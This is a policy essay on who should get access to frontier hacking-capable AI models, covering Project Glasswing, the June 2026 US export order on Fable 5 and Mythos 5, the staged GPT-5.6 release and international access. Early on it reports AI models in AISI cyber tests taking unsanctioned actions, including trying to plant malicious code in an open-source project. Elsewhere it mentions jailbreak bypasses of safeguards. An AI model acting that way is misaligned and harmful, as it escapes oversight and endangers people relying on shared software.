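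This argument may overstate the coalition's advantage, because it is easy to undercount n. If fifty companies each authorise 100 employees, there are 5,000 people whose logins an attacker might steal, the same number as in a programme with 5,000 individual applicants. Suppliers add more. Large companies usually guard their accounts better than a lone researcher does, but they also attract more capable attackers.

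The accounts aren't equally valuable either. A larger programme can give most of its users a version that won't write attacks. If only 500 of the 5,000 accounts had the full capability, attackers would have it for 7 days a year. The programme would then match the coalition if it caught each intruder within about a day and a half.

Such speed is possible when someone is monitoring the models. In August, AISI disclosed that AI models had taken unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests and, in the worst case, had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). AISI was a trusted user that had deliberately switched off some safeguards and given the models internet access. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI ended the tests and isolated the affected systems after detecting the activity, and access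 to the models ended later the same day. No identity check would have prevented the incident, because the models caused it without any outsider breaking in.

A small coalition is therefore probably more secure than a large verified population with the same access, but the difference is smaller than their sizes suggest. The coalition's advantage depends on close monitoring, which is more feasible with few members but not guaranteed. A large programme can close much of the gap by giving the full capability to only a minority of its users and monitoring them closely.

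## Who decides on access

When only a minority of users got a model's full capability in 2026, the developer usually chose them. In June, though, the US government forced one company to withdraw its newest models and reviewed another's customer list. Anthropic and some members of Congress would prefer the law to set out who may restrict a model and on what grounds.

### The developer, the government or the law

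The best argument for letting developers decide is that their staff trained the model, study how people misuse it, and can close an account within minutes. Several companies also sell models of similar strength, so a defender turned away by one can apply to another. But developers also make money from access. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most powerful models while they consider listing their shares. A developer may therefore be tempted to put a large customer ahead of a small water utility, even if more people depend on the utility.

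The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, argues that government should decide because no single company should be free to release systems that undermine national security. It says aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power already have this kind of oversight. Government agencies also have secret intelligence about foreign attackers that developers lack. They can hold every company to the same standard, so that a cautious one doesn't lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. But a government has its own interests. It employs people who break into foreign networks, and it could use its power over releases to punish a company over an unrelated dispute.

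A legislature could set out in law, in advance, who can block a release, what evidence they need, how long the block lasts and who hears an appeal. Developers and customers could then plan around the rules, and officials would have to give reasons that a court could check. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". However, Congress may take years to pass a law, while the leading models change every few months. A law could avoid part of this problem by fixing the procedure and leaving the technical thresholds to an expert agency.

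Even in the spring, Anthropic could not decide on access alone. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had rejected the company's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations then using Mythos. Officials were worried about security, and some, including the AI adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic announced about 150 new members in June.

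### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before the launch and that the government had approved its release. Within three days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

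The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. He warned of criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It left its older models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

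The government gave its reasons piecemeal. In a letter described in Freifeld's report, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Officials also told Anthropic that they believed somebody had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At a House committee hearing in July, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that this was the role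 of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

These statements support a reasonable case for acting first and investigating afterwards. If officials feared that a foreign intelligence service could use the bypass to get Mythos 5's hacking capabilities through an ordinary public account, each further day of access was a risk, and they could reverse a shutdown later. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible. And according to Anthropic, CAISI itself later endorsed the original safeguards.

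Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said defenders did the same work every day with other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, leading developers could release almost nothing new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, supported the company in an open letter on 14 June.

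The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. It is also unclear whether using Fable 5 counts as receiving an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its parameters or code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

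The department could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability from its answers by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule on foreign nationals inside the country excludes compiled software, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government would have had a stronger case if it had only barred foreign employees from handling the parameters, because such handling probably does count as a release. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it.

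### Restoring Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations. The list had more than 100 members, including many large companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). GovCon Wire reported that the department did not say how it had chosen them. Fable 5 stayed off until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. It returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing members, including those abroad.

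Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported bypass. It also promised to give designated officials early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to that model's safeguards, with its engineers available to help test both. It promised to report serious jailbreaks promptly, share its reports on misuse with the government before publishing them, and set aside computing capacity for government research. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

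Those 19 days seem to have added little security, because weaker models could find everything the bypass had revealed. The government's larger gain was influence over future releases. Early access could be valuable if testers find a serious danger in a later model. But officials might have won the same promises without taking Mythos 5 away from defenders for at least two weeks, because Anthropic had already been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

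### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. An unnamed source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios reported that it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

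About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback on them. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models, so it had a strong reason to agree. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a process like this should not become the "long-term default". It agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks, while the two sides worked out a repeatable procedure. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

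| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A binding order under export law | A request |
| Who issued it | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| When | Three days after the launch | Before the launch |
| First users allowed | More than 100 American organisations, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 companies |
| Time until general access | 19 days, for Fable 5 | 13 days |

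During the preview, OpenAI planned to have outside experts keep attacking the safeguards for about two more weeks, and to learn from the partners whether those safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Both tests are worth doing, although 20 companies can't run into every problem that millions of users will. OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking the safeguards itself, so the extra two weeks probably improved them only a little.

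Thirteen days is a very short head start for defenders. By the repair formula used earlier, a company whose repairs take three months on average would have fixed about 13% of its systems in that time, and one whose repairs average two weeks would have fixed about 60%. The benefit may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about the same on one test of exploit writing as Mythos Preview, which Glasswing members had been using since April.

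Officials also gained time to finish their own tests. But they had published no standard for the model to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the preview ended because GPT-5.6 had passed or because two weeks had gone by.

### A voluntary order and a secret framework

On 2 June, before either episode, President Trump had ordered the government to create a regular process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking skill. A developer can ask for that decision while it is still building a model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

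In the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with the other trusted partners, although several press reports describe them as a wait before public release. A developer that followed every step would therefore give the model first to the government, then to a restricted coalition, and finally to the public. The order does not limit how long the coalition stage may last.

All of this is voluntary, and Trump's order bars using its section on model releases to create a compulsory licence. But the government's export powers come from other laws. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball,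 a former AI adviser to Trump, described it as informal licensing without consistent rules.

The detailed framework was due by 1 August. Forlini (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*) reported that officials went through a draft three days later with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reported that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

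The government has good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret. Developers could train their models on the questions, and the questions might reveal what the NSA itself knows how to do. But the government could publish the rules on how officials choose trusted partners, how long a review takes and how a company can contest the result, because those rules wouldn't reveal the test questions.

The White House accord of 29 September, signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and by OpenAI's president, does not settle who may use a new model or when. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers: controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. In practice, the auditor or the board committee might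 still object to a release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord mentions possible future laws but creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reported that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards.

As of early December, neither the order nor the accord requires American developers to get permission before releasing a model. Developers still choose most of their users. But Anthropic reviews applicants for its top tier with the government. The NSA's request to pause research on breaking cryptography also shows that officials can influence what a company does without a formal rule, and the Commerce Department could send another "is informed" letter at any time.

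### Whether selective access concentrates power

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, extends the criticism to the government. It warns that restrictions give control over AI to a few companies and agencies, and that officials can use reviews and export controls to discipline a company that displeases them. The June order raised this suspicion because Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. No published evidence shows that this dispute caused the order. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 count somewhat against that explanation, since OpenAI had no such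 dispute and still had to limit its launch.

The essay also describes how, at launch, Fable 5's filters sent requests flagged as suspected distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. A researcher could have spent days drawing conclusions about Fable 5 from another model's answers. Many researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. Users of a restricted model often can't find out what its developer has restricted unless the developer tells them.

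The Stimson essay recommends putting money and attention into faster patching, sturdier systems and open models. The slow repairs described earlier support the first two. But open models can't settle who should have a new capability in its first few months, and the essay concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. While a capability exists only on one company's servers, that company has to decide who can use it. If it opens the model to everyone, it also makes that choice for hospitals that have not yet patched their systems.

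Somebody therefore has to be a gatekeeper for a while, but there can be more than one. Suppose two developers each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants and admit 1% of criminals. If everyone applies to both and the developers' mistakes are independent, only 1% of honest applicants fail to get into either programme, but about 2% of criminals get into at least one. With a single gatekeeper, the figures are 10% and 1%. Competing gatekeepers are therefore better for moderately dangerous tools, where excluding defenders does most of the harm, and a single one is better when admitting even one attacker could be disastrous. In practice the mistakes overlap, because developers ask for similar documents and may consult the same officials.

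Government control did not make access decisions more open in June. The government published no criteria for choosing the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 or the 20 or so that got GPT-5.6 first. By the autumn, both companies had published at least some of the requirements for their own programmes. Voters can remove a government but not a developer, though that is little help to a small security company that needs a decision on access this month.

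### Uneven access within the US government

American agencies also shared access poorly among themselves. In April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, did not have Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA had it, although the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the Treasury was negotiating for it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that resources were "more limited than I would like".

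On 2 June, Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview about a week later, some nine weeks after Anthropic launched it. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model. Officials had discussed having CISA coordinate Mythos scans across federal networks, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026).

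Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 because of the export order, which was meant to keep the model away from foreign intelligence services. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites an official who said those affected included the agency's red teams, who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses. Their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic had switched Mythos 5 off for all of the project's members. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements.

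Other agencies might have spotted the problem if the Commerce Department had consulted them first. Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Export licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter doesn't require their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that major policies increasingly came through private letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply equally to everyone.

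Export law provides for consultation and public notice before the government controls an emerging technology. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether his department had followed that procedure. They also asked whether it had tested rival models by the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide whether to restore access. Kessler told the committee he expected more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

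Congress could keep the fast procedure for emergencies but make any order issued under it lapse after 14 days unless the department had consulted the affected agencies, given the developer its evidence and published an unclassified explanation. Lutnick would then have had to meet these conditions by 26 June or let the Fable 5 order end. A statute that only added another slow procedure would change little if officials could still choose a faster one with no conditions.

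## Which countries get access

Defenders outside the United States lost access under the June order, and no law Congress passes will give them a vote on the next order. Most were already in a weak position, because foreign organisations generally joined Project Glasswing later than American ones and waited longer for new models. Many relied entirely on patches that members wrote.

### Who had what, and when

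| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | To what |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Invited organisations, most of them large American companies | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations | Mythos 5, restored after the order |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers, with no stated nationality condition | Mythos 5's findings, through Claude Security |
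| 1 September | A set of American organisations | Mythos 5.1 |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Vetted applicants, with no stated nationality condition | Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times obtained a list of countries from a person familiar with the matter, and Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats it. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance; France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland; and India, Japan and South Korea. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15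 Countries* names Samsung, NATO and ENISA among the members.

Together with the United States, these countries have roughly 30% of the world's population, and more than half of those people live in India. The list includes only seven of the EU's 27 members and no African, Latin American or Middle Eastern country. It may be incomplete, and Anthropic said at the time that it meant to extend the project's geographical reach much further. Access evidently didn't require a military alliance with the United States, since India and Switzerland have none. But being on the list doesn't mean that a country's defenders in general had access, since 150 organisations spread over 15 countries would average ten each, even if none were American.

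Britain had a different kind of access, for testing the models. AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking skill and, before Fable 5 launched, attacked its safeguards. British officials learned from these tests how dangerous the models were, which helped them advise companies, but testing a model doesn't find the flaws in a hospital's software. The arrangement was also voluntary, and AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

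The June order undid part of the expansion. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and Dragos, both American companies, kept access to Mythos Preview but ENISA did not. ENISA may not have started using the model by then, since *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) describes its access at that stage as a promise. On 10 September, EU spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5.

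BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the negotiations at five months. The export order explains only a small part of that time, since it was in force for 18 of the 100 days between the June expansion and Regnier's announcement. Nieuws.nl reported that the two sides spent much of the summer negotiating over how far ENISA could use the model. The headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) slightly overstates the access, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier and ENISA did not get it.

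Mythos 5.1 was limited to American organisations in September, but since 6 October foreigners have been able to apply through the three-tier verification programme, which now also includes Mythos 5.2. Earlier reports of the limit are out of date. The technology site tbreak (2026) took it from Anthropic's launch announcement, in which the company also said it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic's December rules for the programme list no excluded countries. They include a route for government teams that attack their own systems to test them, and don't require the government to be American.

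Applicants still need an Anthropic account, which the company offers only in supported countries. These include Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Nigeria but not China or Russia. In October Anthropic said that it also weighed the risk that somebody would divert the capabilities or that a government would compel access to them. The December rules omit this passage, but the company may still consider those risks. The US government helps to review every application for the top tier, so access for a French firm that tests power grids, for example, still depends partly on US officials.

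OpenAI's programme probably reaches more countries, since an individual can apply with a government-issued photo ID. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got Mythos 5. Astra had launched only a week earlier, but it was also going to paying customers within days, so this doesn't show that ENISA got the version with the fewest safeguards. An open application form is also weak evidence that many Brazilian or Kenyan defenders have applied and passed.

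### The fairness argument

Attackers can reach any country with an internet connection, so people in excluded countries face AI-assisted attacks without the best AI-assisted defence. The attackers may not be targeting them specifically. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts.

Exclusion could also leave a country worse off than if the coalition did not exist. As members' systems become harder to attack, criminals may turn to easier targets elsewhere. Nobody has measured this effect for Glasswing, and members' patches to shared software also help protect excluded countries.

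IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a member of the European Parliament asked an Anthropic representative what the company was doing to keep people safe "not only in the U.S. but also in Europe" and to prevent the model from being "weaponized for geopolitical gain". The representative pointed to Glasswing. That is a reasonable answer for software that Europeans and Americans share, but not for programs that only a few local companies use.

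Members have a selfish reason to care about such software. In June 2017 Russian military hackers broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and hid malicious code called NotPetya in its updates. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine had the program installed, and the code spread from there through the networks of the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. A coalition that picks members largely by how many people an attack on them could affect would have been unlikely to choose the maker of M.E.Doc, a program few people outside Ukraine had heard of.

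The fairness argument is weaker when made against Anthropic alone, because other developers were going to reach the capability anyway and most countries are probably better off with Glasswing than if Anthropic had told nobody about its model. The argument is much stronger against a rule based on nationality, because a Kenyan bank can hire certified testers and buy security keys but can't change its nationality.

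### The security argument

Each country that joins brings its own officials, suppliers and networks, any of which a hostile intelligence service might compromise. Each country also brings its own laws. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of networked products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. A company bound by such a rule can't promise Anthropic that it will keep a finding to itself until the patch is ready.

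Microsoft already treats security companies differently by country when it shares details of software flaws. It gives companies in many countries these details shortly before it releases patches, so that they can prepare defences for their customers. In July 2025 hackers began exploiting flaws in its SharePoint software at about the time it issued the first patches, and Microsoft looked into whether one of these companies had leaked the details. The following month it said it had stopped giving demonstration code to companies in countries that, like China, require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies would instead get a written description when the patch came out. Microsoft judged the risk serious enough to make this change, though nobody has publicly established that there was a leak.

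Friendly governments can misuse defensive access too. An agency might search common software for flaws in the name of defence, report the minor ones and keep the most useful ones for spying. The NSA reportedly used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, and by then somebody had stolen its attack tool. Several countries on the June list have agencies that break into foreign networks, as the United States does. A developer can see from its records that an agency found a flaw, but not what the agency did with it.

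These are better reasons for vetting organisations than for excluding countries. A company in Ghana that writes hospital software is a less attractive target for Russian intelligence than NATO, which RTTNews lists among the members. Country matters where local law compels disclosure, and a developer can ask about that directly. The security argument had also weakened by September, because GLM-5.3 had been public for 13 days when the EU announced ENISA's access to Mythos 5. By then, keeping Mythos 5 from Europe could deny hostile intelligence services only the capabilities that GLM-5.3 lacked.

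### The European response

On 15 June, three days after the order, the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, and remained a reliable partner. News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) also quotes Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, complaining that Germany and Europe depended on American goodwill for the strongest models. Anselm Küsters of the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a German think tank, called jailbreaks a problematic justification for a worldwide withdrawal, because every model can be jailbroken.

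Virkkunen was asking for cooperation, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, also called the order another example of why the EU needed technological autonomy (Jones, 2026, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*). On 7 July, the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations, which relied on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos.

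The Commission had little choice in the short term. By its own assessment, Europe lacks the data centres it needs to become more independent, and no plan could supply those in a few months. Negotiation eventually worked, though ENISA had to wait another 65 days after the plan came out. The EU also has an advantage that few others have, because companies must follow its rules to sell to its market of about 450 million people. It still needed five months to get an older model for one agency, so Kenya would probably have struggled to get anything by negotiating alone.

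### Domestic and Chinese alternatives

An excluded country can try to build its own model or download a Chinese one. Building one takes years of investment, whereas a well-equipped security team can have a downloaded model running within days. After June, open-weight models also appealed to foreign governments because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers.

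A downloaded model has its own drawbacks. The user has to supply expensive hardware and gets no monitoring against misuse by its own staff. A government might also worry that a Chinese developer had trained the model to overlook certain flaws, which would be hard to detect. Moonshot or Z.ai could also stop publishing its best models, and existing copies would then slowly fall behind. Still, a country with no American model has to choose between these risks and a weaker defence.

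The American policy may therefore undermine one of its aims. If foreign security companies build their products around GLM-5.3 because they can't count on access to Mythos, they have less reason to switch back when American developers give them access. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, and losing those customers would not help. So far this is mostly a prediction. The European statements show that officials wanted to depend less on American models, but they aren't evidence that any agency chose a Chinese model because of the June order.

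### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have bargained over dual-use technology before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries able to help them develop it agreed to do so. Article VI committed every party, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament.

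Most countries without nuclear weapons kept their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Three of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb.

The benefits have been more uneven. The IAEA helps about 150 countries with work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Its main fund for this depends on voluntary contributions and has a target of around €100 million a year, or less than €700,000 per country. Exporters also became stricter after 1974, when India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sensitive equipment.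 In 2008 the group exempted India from one of its central rules. India had refused the bargain, but the exemption gave it access to nuclear trade that other countries had accepted full inspections to obtain. The world's stockpile of warheads has fallen by more than 80% since the mid-1980s, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed.

An equivalent treaty for hacking models would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors can measure uranium and count fuel rods, but anybody can copy a downloaded model without leaving a trace. Building a bomb also takes years and a large industrial plant, which gives other states time to notice, whereas an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview within five months. Excluded countries have so far made no promise of restraint that they could trade for access. If Kenya promised not to build a hacking model, nobody would be much safer while other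 developers kept publishing theirs.

The treaty is more useful as a warning about vague promises. It obliged countries to help one another but did not specify how much, and suppliers later decided for themselves what was too sensitive to share. Anthropic's intention to expand abroad is similarly vague, with no number of countries and no date.

### The influenza framework

The dispute that led to the World Health Organization's influenza agreement was much closer to the one over Mythos. Around the end of 2006 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu was killing people, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's laboratories. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that would protect others, while Indonesians had no assurance that they would be able to get or afford it.

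WHO member states settled the dispute in May 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that receives samples signs a contract with the WHO and picks at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as doses are produced, or reserve at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the laboratory network also together pay about $28 million a year.

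The payments have supported laboratories and disease monitoring in poorer countries, and the contracts cover roughly a tenth of the world's expected vaccine production in a flu pandemic. Nobody knows yet whether companies would deliver the doses, because there has been no flu pandemic since the framework began. In the last one, in 2009, the WHO distributed only 78 million donated doses, to 77 countries. The framework doesn't cover coronaviruses, so it secured no vaccines against Covid-19. Companies can also now design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample, and it is unclear what they owe when they do.

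Indonesia had something the manufacturers needed, but most countries outside Glasswing have much less to offer an AI developer. They could share data on new attacks and knowledge of locally used software. They could also promise to report every flaw they found to the maintainers instead of keeping some for espionage. That would answer part of the security argument, although a developer could not fully check that they kept the promise.

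In another respect, software is easier to share than vaccines, because a patch can protect every country at almost no extra cost, while each vaccine dose given to one country leaves one fewer for the others. Rich countries therefore have less reason to hold back patches than they had to hold back vaccines in 2009.

A contract between the WHO and a company may still fail if the company's own government intervenes. In 2009 Australia made the vaccine maker CSL meet Australian needs before it filled an American order. The June order did something similar to Anthropic's foreign customers, and no promise from Anthropic could have prevented it. A reliable arrangement would have to bind the US government as well as the company.

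The framework's best idea is to settle terms before the emergency. A company that wants virus samples has to sign in advance, when it doesn't yet know who will need the vaccine most. The EU started negotiating over Mythos after the model existed, and was still negotiating when Mythos's head start over GLM-5.3 ended.

### What excluded countries could get without full access

Patches are the easiest benefit to extend to everyone, and this already largely happens. They don't help with software that only one country uses, such as the systems behind M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that most Kenyan adults rely on. They also endanger people who install them slowly, and some computers never get them. BSA, a software industry group, estimated in 2018 that more than half of the software on computers in the Middle East and Africa was unlicensed, compared with about a sixth in North America, and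 unlicensed copies often miss updates. A cheap legal upgrade would help these users more than a place in Glasswing.

Sharing findings works best when developers separate the warning from the technical details. In December the NSA briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the cryptographic weaknesses, while much of the world had to rely on public statements. A developer could instead warn every willing national agency on the same day without revealing the method. For an ordinary flaw, it could send the technical details when the patch comes out, and earlier only to the people who have to write the patch. Microsoft's new terms for companies under reporting rules are similar, and they show that a developer can share some information with a distrusted country without giving it a working attack.

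Services that give customers a model's findings without access to the model can cover the national software that patches miss. A payment company in Nairobi could hire an approved security firm to run Mythos on its code, since Anthropic's rules for these managed services don't restrict the customer's nationality. Claude Security is another route. It moved to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to tbreak, so an Enterprise customer abroad could get that model's findings while Anthropic still gave only American organisations direct access.

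Fable 5.1, a public model, has also been able to look for flaws in source code since the same date, though it refuses to write exploits or search compiled programs. A small software company in any country Anthropic supports can pay for this without applying for access. But it has to send its code to an American company, and another order like June's could stop the service halfway through a scan. A government might accept those risks for a booking system but not for a military network.

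Testing by national institutes gives a country independent knowledge of coming capabilities. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 showed defenders everywhere that attackers could now download a model with that level of skill. The international network of AI safety institutes founded in 2024 includes Japan, South Korea and Kenya, so a developer could offer members early testing without building a new organisation. The host government has to pay for skilled staff and secure computers, and testing alone doesn't fix any vulnerabilities. For a country with few such specialists, helping local companies use output-only services should come first.

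Funding could follow the influenza model. Anthropic plans to give out its $35 million in open-source credits at first through a small number of larger pilot grants. Reserving a tenth of the fund would provide $3.5 million for software used mainly in countries outside the June list. The credits pay only for use of Claude, so the projects would also need money for engineers to check the findings and write the patches.
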